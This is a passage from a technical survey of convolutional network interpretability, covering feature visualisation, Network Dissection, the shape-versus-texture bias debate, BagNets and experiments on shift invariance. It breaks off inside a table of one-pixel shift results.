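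Their result on deformations depends on the same condition. If a network does not amplify differences, deforming an image changes the features by no more than it changes the image itself, and that change is small for some classes of images, such as those without very fine detail. This bound is weaker than Mallat's, which limits the effect of a shift more tightly as the window widens. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to discrete signals, the kind that real networks process, and derives bounds on the networks' sensitivity to shifts and deformations. These bounds are upper limits, so the features of a particular trained network may change far less, and finding out how much they change requires measurement.

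## What images and labelled concepts show about features at each depth

Training determines what each filter responds to, so the abstraction claim needs evidence from trained networks. Most of the well-known evidence dates from 2013 to 2020 and concerns AlexNet, VGG-16 and InceptionV1, a 2014 Google classifier also called GoogLeNet.

### Projecting activations back to pixels

A first-layer filter acts directly on pixels, so its weights can be displayed as a small picture. The weights of later filters don't form a recognisable picture because those filters act on feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead ran the network backwards to map a later filter's activations back to pixels.

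Zeiler and Fergus trained a close relative of AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To see what caused a particular activation, they fed in the image, kept that activation and set all others in its layer to zero. They then undid the pooling, applied ReLU, and convolved the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This gave a pattern in the layer below, and they repeated the steps until they reached the pixels.

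Max pooling has no exact inverse, so the method records where each maximum was. In the earlier example, [0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] pools to [0, 3, 0, 0], and the record places the 3 in the first cell of its window. Undoing the pooling gives [0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], with the 1 lost. The records come from one particular image, so the resulting picture looks like a fragment of that image. Because the records supply the positions, a sharp and well-placed picture is not evidence that the activation itself contains an exact position.

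Zeiler and Fergus looked at the nine strongest activations of each feature map in the validation images. AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, so they changed the filter size and stride in their version to fix this. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 maps responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 maps were more specific to classes, responding to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 maps responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

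This sequence matches the common account, with some exceptions. For one map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, the nine image patches had little in common, and the projections showed that the map responded to a background texture, the grass behind the objects.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest layer-5 map. The activity dropped when the square covered the region shown in the projected picture, which supports the method. But the classification did not always depend on the strongest feature. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

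### Synthesising an image for a unit

A photograph that activates a unit strongly contains many things besides the cause of the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, therefore create an image from scratch. They start from random noise and use the network's derivatives to change the pixels step by step, so that the activation rises. For channel *k* the result is roughly

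$$x^* = \arg\max_x\left[\sum_{i,j} y_k(i,j) - R(x)\right]$$

where *R* penalises unnatural images. Without such a restriction, the method produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Some restrictions penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which also suppresses real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A third approach uses a model of natural images, and then it is unclear how much of the picture comes from that model. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post that announced the article, describes the resulting pictures for GoogLeNet as a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

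A single generated image can be misleading about what a unit responds to. For one unit in a middle layer, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For a unit in a later layer, the same procedure produced several kinds of ball.

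The formula sums over all positions, which hides how a feature depends on layout. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, point out that maximising a whole channel gives a shift-invariant picture by construction. One of their units responds to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, with rays towards the bottom left. When they maximise the whole channel instead, the picture becomes a field of oriented edges and this arrangement disappears. The familiar galleries of textures therefore make late features look less dependent on layout than they are.

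Later tests raised doubts about synthetic images. In 2021, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. Synthetic images helped only a little, and no more than photographs that strongly activated the unit. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose synthetic images show arbitrary pictures even though the networks behave normally on photographs. A synthetic image is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about a unit, to be checked against photographs and weights.

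### Invariance in early layers

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that invariance increases with depth, based on their pictures and a test with shifted images. Cadena and colleagues examined single units in the early and middle layers of VGG-19 and found a more complicated pattern.

A unit's best image reveals nothing about which changes the unit tolerates. Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ together and maximise

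$$\sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda\min_{i\ne j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *y* is the unit's activation, *P* the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and *d* the distance between two images in the preceding layer's activations. The researchers increase λ, which makes the images more varied, as long as the average activation stays above 90% of its maximum.

In conv3_1, the fifth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, this method could at least double the smallest distance between images, and for some units multiply it by up to 100. Units with random weights tolerated much less variety, so the invariance comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

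Units differ in which changes to a pattern they tolerate. One responds to a dark grid regardless of the position and orientation of its lines. Another responds to a circular shape in many sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field. To measure shift invariance, Cadena and colleagues create a texture twice as large as the receptive field and compare the unit's average response to all crops of the texture with its response to the individually optimised images. Units that score high tend to tolerate few deformations of shape, and vice versa.

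Higher layers tended to be less shift-invariant than lower ones, most visibly within the third block, where the measurements end. ResNet-50 had almost no grid-type units at comparable depths. The drop in shift invariance is compatible with a network's output becoming more stable with depth, because the measure concerns shifts inside one unit's receptive field. But it does rule out the idea that each layer makes every feature a little more tolerant of position. A unit that responds only to a particular arrangement of lines has to be sensitive to where those lines are.

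### From edges to curves to a car

Reading the weights between layers shows how a network builds such arrangements. The first convolutional layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges or stripes of one orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how later layers combine lines and short curves into curve detectors. In layer mixed3b, each curve detector responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

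A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a short-curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation. A positive weight in a cell means a short curve at that position raises the full curve detector's activation. The strong positive weights lie along an arc, so the full curve detector adds up short curves at successive points of a longer curve. A short curve elsewhere in the grid would add little or nothing.

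Olah and colleagues support this reading with several independent tests. The synthetic images, photographs and artificial drawings that activate the units all contain curves of the expected orientation. As they rotate a photograph, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts. They also set all the weights by hand according to their explanation and obtained units that behave much like the originals. The account is still simplified, because it leaves many small weights unexplained and the grids come from multiplying two successive convolutions, which ignores the ReLU between them.

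The curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. In later layers, a dog-head detector combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector combines wheels and windows. The car detector has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part.

A small example shows how this affects position. It has a column of eight cells, numbered from the top, and a filter three cells high. The filter's weights are (1, 0, −1) for the window channel and (−1, 0, 1) for the wheel channel, and its constant is −1.

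| Windows | Wheels | Output after ReLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | Row 4 | 1 in row 3, 0 elsewhere | 1/8 |
| Row 4 | Row 6 | 1 in row 5, 0 elsewhere | 1/8 |
| Row 4 | Row 2 | 0 everywhere | 0 |
| Row 2 | Row 6 | 0 everywhere | 0 |

When the whole car moves down two rows, the peak moves with it and the average stays the same. The response disappears if the wheels are above the windows or too far below them. The feature is abstract and depends strongly on the relative position of the car's parts.

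InceptionV1 has separate paths for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit responds to either. Unlike equivariance to shifts, this tolerance of pose had to develop during training.

These examples come from one network, and Olah and colleagues selected them after long study. They call their general claims speculative. Other units are hard to describe as detecting a single feature. One in the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious feature in common. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and suspect that the network spreads some features over many units so that it can fit more features into a limited number of them. For example, the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over units that respond mainly to other things.

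### Counting detectors by layer

Finding out how typical the selected examples are requires scoring every unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

For each channel *k* they first find a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Then they compare it with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for each concept *c*:

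$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. A channel counts as a detector if its best concept scores above 0.04. This cutoff is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight. But the strict activation threshold also keeps scores down. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the map's region only 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, even when the region lies entirely inside the concept.

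Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate AlexNet's first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appear in conv5. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give counts for an AlexNet that classifies scenes. These counts rest on short descriptions that people wrote after seeing each unit's top image patches, and that other people then confirmed:

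| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

The share of described units that respond to colours or textures falls from 96% in conv1 to 18% in conv5, while the share that respond to objects rises from 4% to 59%. The largest change is between conv2 and conv3, and the number of object units hardly changes afterwards. In conv5, 35 units still respond to colours or textures, and 62 have no confirmed description.

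The automatic labels are less reliable in early layers. People accepted 71% of them in conv5 but only 37% in conv1, where the vocabulary of colours and textures often did not describe what the unit responded to. The descriptions are also based on top patches, which show only a unit's strongest responses.

Whole objects outnumber parts by seven to one in this network, although the common account mentions parts of objects. One reason is the training task. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) found that part detectors emerge much less in an AlexNet trained on scenes than in one trained to detect objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that 115 units in a scene network's last pooled maps did not detect objects, and warned that the network might use other kinds of representation alongside objects.

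Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 that classifies scenes, using a segmentation model in place of human labels. The units of conv5_1 matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, while those of conv5_3, two layers later, matched 51 and 22. So parts do come before objects, but the change happens within the last three convolutional layers.

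Their experiments also show that the network uses these units. Setting four of the 512 channels in conv5_3 to zero lowered its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. These four channels respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing the twenty most important channels lowered that accuracy to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene classes.

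Depth alone does not produce object detectors, because the training task also affects which concepts a late layer contains. AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as tracking patches in video, had many texture detectors in conv5 but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour. The abstraction claim therefore applies to networks trained on particular tasks.

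### Concepts spread over several channels

A layer can represent a concept even if every unit scores low for it. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by rotating the 256-dimensional activations of conv5, which replaces each channel with a random mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Yet when Zhou and colleagues retrained the dense layers of a scene network on rotated activations, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation.

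The rotation also doesn't affect how well a linear concept detector can do. If *Q* is the rotation matrix, then $w\cdot a = (Qw)\cdot(Qa)$, so a detector with rotated weights gives the same scores as the original. The number of interpretable units in a layer is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would do on it.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how concepts are distributed by training one weight per channel. To outline a concept, they compute at each position

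$$M(x;w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\right)$$

where $A_k$ is the feature map of channel *k*, $T_k$ its threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. To decide whether an image contains the concept at all, they train a linear classifier after global average pooling. Both are translation-invariant probes.

In AlexNet's conv5, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in classification. It did worse at classification for 133 concepts, mostly because they had too few training images; 103 of them had at most 20 positive ones. Performance improved with depth for most kinds of concept, but not for colours.

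The number of channels needed depends on the concept and the task. Outlining worked best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, most kinds of concept needed about 50. Channels also respond to more than one concept. For example, one in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used Network Dissection and Net2Vec, including a 16-channel version, as its baselines.

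The learned weights show that the training task affects what a detector's direction means. When Fong and Vedaldi trained detectors to outline concepts, the nearest concepts to "dog" were cat and horse. When they trained detectors to classify whole images, the nearest were muzzle and paw, which are reliable clues that an image contains a dog.

Fong and Vedaldi also checked how much the usual practice of showing only a unit's top images overstates how well it detects a concept. For many pictures of dogs and trains, the best single channel had no overlap with the object, often because its activation never passed the threshold. Its strongest examples looked convincing, but its weaker ones were uninterpretable. The weighted combination gave informative outlines even for many examples near the bottom of the range.

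A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations without labelled concepts. It is a small network that approximates an activation vector *a* as

$$a \approx c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where *c* is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions and a penalty keeps most of the coefficients $f_i$ at zero. There can be more directions than channels, so features that share a unit can receive separate directions. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1. She found curve detectors for orientations that the individual units had left uncovered, and directions that split some polysemantic units into simpler features. This revises the inventory of *Zoom In* without changing its account of how curves arise from simpler lines.

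### What changes in the dense layers

Network Dissection compares feature maps with labelled regions, so it cannot score a dense layer. Evidence on how features change between the last convolutional layer and the dense layers comes from other experiments.

*Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) uses rendered objects to vary viewpoint and style (the object's particular design) separately. In AlexNet, viewpoint accounts for 26.4% of the variation in the last pooled maps, 19.4% in fc6 and 15.6% in fc7, while style's share rises from 28.2% to 40.3% and then 49.4%. The dense layers thus depend more on which object is present and less on viewpoint, as the abstraction claim would predict, but viewpoint still affects fc7.

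Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on successive layers of their network to recognise objects in two other image collections. On Caltech-256, accuracy rose from 24.6% on layer 1 to 65.6% on layer 5, the last convolutional layer, and 71.7% on layer 7, the second dense layer. On the smaller Caltech-101, accuracy was 86.2% on layer 5 and 85.5% on layer 7. Most of the gain came from the convolutional layers, and the dense layers improved accuracy further only on Caltech-256.

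Dense layers may be worse than convolutional layers for detecting parts of objects. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded how the features changed. They compared the signs of these changes between photographs, with lower scores for more consistent changes. In layer 5, covering the right eye, left eye or nose scored 0.067, 0.069 and 0.079, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. In layer 7, the three scores were 0.068 or 0.069, and random parts scored 0.073, a difference well within the margin of error. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers are distinguishing breeds. Five photographs are a small sample, but the result is a reason to try layer 5 before layer 7 when detecting a dog's eye.

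## Experiments on whether late features respond to shape or texture

A unit that responds to dog heads in photographs may be responding to fur. Dog heads and fur nearly always appear together, so the photographs that most strongly activate the unit would look the same in either case. When researchers varied the synthetic images for apparent dog-head units, they found at least one that responded to fur. Similarly, a whole network could recognise an elephant by its trunk, legs and outline, or by a patch of grey wrinkled skin. The difference also matters for position, because an outline depends on the relative positions of its parts, whereas a texture looks much the same wherever one samples it.

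### The shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on images without texture. The networks scored far below people on black silhouettes and line drawings of edges. But networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on images that don't look like photographs, so the low scores could reflect unfamiliar images as much as missing texture. The researchers therefore made fairly natural-looking images in which the shape of one object conflicts with the texture of another.

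They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its feature maps in a trained network match those of one picture and its texture statistics match those of another. For channels *k* and *l* the texture statistic is

$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} y_k(i,j)\,y_l(i,j)$$

which is large if the two channels tend to be active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so *G* records which features occur together and loses where they occur.

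The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 close-ups of such things as animal skin. For manufactured objects with no obvious texture, the researchers used crowds of them, such as many bottles side by side. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had classified every source picture correctly. Ten people saw each of the 1,280 combined images for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 categories onto the same 16. They then computed

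$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

from the number of answers that matched the shape and the number that matched the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Other participants, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

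The shape-bias formula excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, giving a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The answers for the remaining 40% matched neither.

Training accounts for much of the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They suspected that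 the preference for texture came from the usual practice of training on random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a photograph and so often cut off the object's outline. Training on central crops raised AlexNet's shape bias from 28.2% to 37.5%. Larger random crops, together with blur, noise, colour distortion and longer training, brought ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

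Hermann and colleagues also extracted more shape information from networks' later layers than the networks' classifications reflected. A probe for a shape concept might therefore succeed even in a network that classifies images mostly by texture.

### Classifying from small patches

If texture is enough for ImageNet, a network should be able to do well without ever seeing a whole object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks, called BagNets. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. A unit in the last feature maps then depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The network computes 2,048 features *f* for each patch $x_p$, scores them for each category *c* and averages the scores over all *N* patches:

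$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_c\cdot f(x_p)$$

The order of the patches does not affect the sum, so the network cannot use their arrangement. An image of five separate wheels would give it stronger evidence for a bicycle than an image of an actual bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on both versions of ImageNet. The figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right category is among the five highest scores:

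| | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge's own ImageNet figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for 17-pixel patches and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. A 17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of the image, yet a network restricted to such patches matches AlexNet. The restriction reduces accuracy far more on the stylised images, so ResNet-50 must be using evidence from larger regions there.

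A patch 33 pixels wide can contain a shape, so the ImageNet column does not prove that texture suffices. BagNets identify flamingos largely by their beaks, and eyes and legs provide much of the evidence for animals in general. Some of the patches do not show the object at all. The best evidence for a tench, a large fish, is often a patch showing fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

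BagNets show that small features can solve the task, which leaves open whether ordinary networks solve it that way. For VGG-16 the evidence is fairly strong. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which roughly preserves the local features but destroys the global shape. VGG-16's accuracy went from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. They also covered separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet the effects of sufficiently distant patches simply add up:

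$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

where each $\delta_i$ is the change to one patch. A network that checks whether the wheels are below the windows would violate the equation, since the value of a wheel depends on the presence of the window. VGG-16 deviated little for patches more than 30 pixels apart.

Deeper networks deviated more and lost less confidence when the researchers covered the patches that mattered most to a BagNet. When 100 of these 8 × 8-pixel patches were covered, the average probability of the leading category was 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Findings about VGG-16 are therefore a poor guide to its successors.

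### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test itself. Its texture images also contain colours and pieces of contour. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. The participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the point about the background. When they filled a silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced.

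Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still depend on the other to classify ordinary photographs. So they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people saw the same pictures briefly and chose from a list of written category names.

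| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The same ResNet-50 architecture keeps more than twice as much accuracy when trained with a modern recipe that uses stronger augmentation, although newer recipes do not always help, as with EfficientNet. The training images also matter. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial images depended more on texture.

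This conflicts less with the BagNet results than the titles suggest. The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits entirely inside one in only about 2% of its possible positions, and the shuffle would cut through nearly every patch a BagNet uses. With the 3 × 3 grid, more than 40% of the windows stay whole. One would therefore expect a steep fall between the two grids from a network that recognises beaks and eyes but ignores their arrangement.

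Part of the dispute is about how to define "texture" and "shape". Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture and acknowledge that a texture may contain local shapes. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count part-level contours as shape. A feature that responds to the neck of a bottle can therefore be a texture feature by the first definition and a shape feature by the second.

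Another weakness of these numbers is that the interventions differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also introduces artificial edges between the tiles. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto otherwise intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on the shuffled versions, so the seams lower the score considerably, but rearranging the tiles lowers it much more.

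### Two responses from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for the unequal strength. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measure *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an intervention is then

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

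which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They used Gaussian blur against texture and, in place of shuffling, a smooth warping of the image against shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

The comparison is fairer, but it depends on an index of separability in hand-designed features, which may not match what a trained network or a person could still use. The blur is also less selective than the warping. In Jiang and colleagues' check, blur reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.57 of its original value, while warping left both texture measures above 0.8. Some of the loss under blur may come from damage to contours, which would make it evidence for local shape.

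In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original images and found many of them hard to recognise. The people they tested agreed more about the shapes (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the textures (0.29). The human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to textures that people could not identify. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they classified the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues also point out that a network scoring 8% on shape and 2% on texture gets the same shape bias as one scoring 80% and 20%.

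They built a replacement from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, and showed each cue without the other. Convolutional networks averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. The gap does not measure a preference, because the two halves use different categories. But the networks had a thousand categories to choose from, so to reach 46% on shapes alone they must have learned a good deal about shape.

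### What "more abstract" can mean

The abstraction claim conflates at least three properties: late features can draw on a larger region of the image, make categories easier to tell apart, and correspond to parts that a person would name.

Receptive fields grow with depth because of the architecture, but their size only limits how much of the image a unit can use. In VGG-16 the limit is 212 pixels for the last pooled maps, while Brendel and Bethge found little interaction between image regions more than 30 pixels apart. The claim that later features are more useful for classification has the best support, since linear classifiers trained on successive layers generally improve with depth. None of the experiments on shape and texture is evidence against this claim, and BagNets show that features can become very useful while remaining local.

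The evidence for human-like parts is mixed. Beaks and eyes are parts in the ordinary sense, and convolutional networks depend on local contours. But people kept 76% of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, while the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%, so people must be using something that this network lacks. A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network has it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured sensitivity to the configuration of whole objects in 86 networks, and neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias fully explained the differences between them.

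Most of these tests score a network's final answer, which is a weak guide to what any single unit responds to. GoogLeNet followed texture in 69% of its decisions between shape and texture, yet InceptionV1, a network of the same design, contains a car detector that needs windows above wheels. Its dog-head detector takes input from eyes, a snout and fur, so it uses both shape and texture, and how much each contributes has to be measured in that unit.

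## Experiments that shift the image

The most direct test of position invariance is to shift an image and compare the network's activations, predicted category or accuracy before and after. The same network can look stable by one of these measures and unstable by another.

### Measures of shift sensitivity

The simplest measure is the distance between a layer's activations for an image *x* and for its shifted copy $T_t x$, which is zero if the layer is invariant. For a convolutional layer this distance can be large even when the layer is perfectly equivariant, because a map that has moved by one cell has different numbers in many of its cells. Zhang therefore moves the original features by the same amount before comparing them:

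$$d\big(T_t f(x),\; f(T_t x)\big)$$

Here *d* is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. This version is zero for an equivariant layer, so it isolates the loss of equivariance caused by subsampling.

A small distance can also mislead. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found that some untrained networks produce nearly the same activations for every image. Shifted copies of an object then look alike only because everything looks alike. Their correction is

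$$I = \frac{T-U}{1-U}$$

where *T* is the average cosine similarity between an object's activations at two positions, and *U* is the average similarity between different objects at those positions. If *T* is 0.95 and *U* is 0.9, the invariance score is only 0.5. A score of 0 means that moving an object changes the activations as much as replacing it with another object.

Other measures use only the network's output. Zhang's classification consistency is the share of cases in which a network assigns the same category to two randomly shifted versions of an image, whether or not that category is correct. As *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out, a network that outputs zeros for every image is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. Consistency also treats a change of category the same whether the network's probabilities changed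 slightly or greatly. Azulay and Weiss therefore report two numbers, the probability that the top category changes and the average change in the probability the network gives to that category.

The third approach is to train a network on objects at one position and measure its accuracy on the same objects at other positions. This is the most demanding test, because the network has to recognise objects at positions where it has never seen them.

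### Small shifts and the whole frame

A network can be consistent under small shifts without being invariant across the frame. An object 50 pixels wide has 175 possible horizontal positions in an image 224 pixels wide. Suppose a network labels it a cup in the 88 leftmost positions and a bowl in the other 87. Shifting the object one pixel to the right changes the label at only one of 174 starting positions, so the network is 99.4% consistent under one-pixel shifts. But its labels at two randomly chosen positions agree only about half the time.

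Conversely, a network could recognise the cup in even columns and miss it in odd ones. It would fail every one-pixel test but still find the cup at half the positions in every part of the frame. A result therefore applies only to the range of shifts tested, which varies widely between experiments.

### The first layer against the top layer

Zeiler and Fergus ran an early test of this kind on their version of AlexNet. They shifted five photographs vertically by varying amounts and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and shifted activations in layer 1 and in layer 7, the second dense layer. Small shifts changed the layer 1 activations dramatically. They changed the layer 7 activations less, and the distance there grew roughly in proportion to the shift. The probability of the correct category stayed stable.

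This is weaker evidence for the position claim than it seems. Layer 1 is convolutional, and the plain distance counts the movement of its maps as change, so equivariance predicts a large value there. The roughly proportional growth in layer 7 means that the dense activations keep changing as the image moves, while the category stays the same. Zeiler and Fergus did not divide their distances by the distance between different photographs, so we cannot tell whether the change in layer 7 is small compared with the difference between two objects. Five photographs are also too few to estimate how often a shift changes the answer.

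### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss measured how often that happens. They took six trained networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, and tested each on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one procedure they cut a random square from the photograph, enlarged or reduced it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In another they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background and moved it by one pixel. These are the probabilities that the top category changed:

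| | Shifted square | Small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

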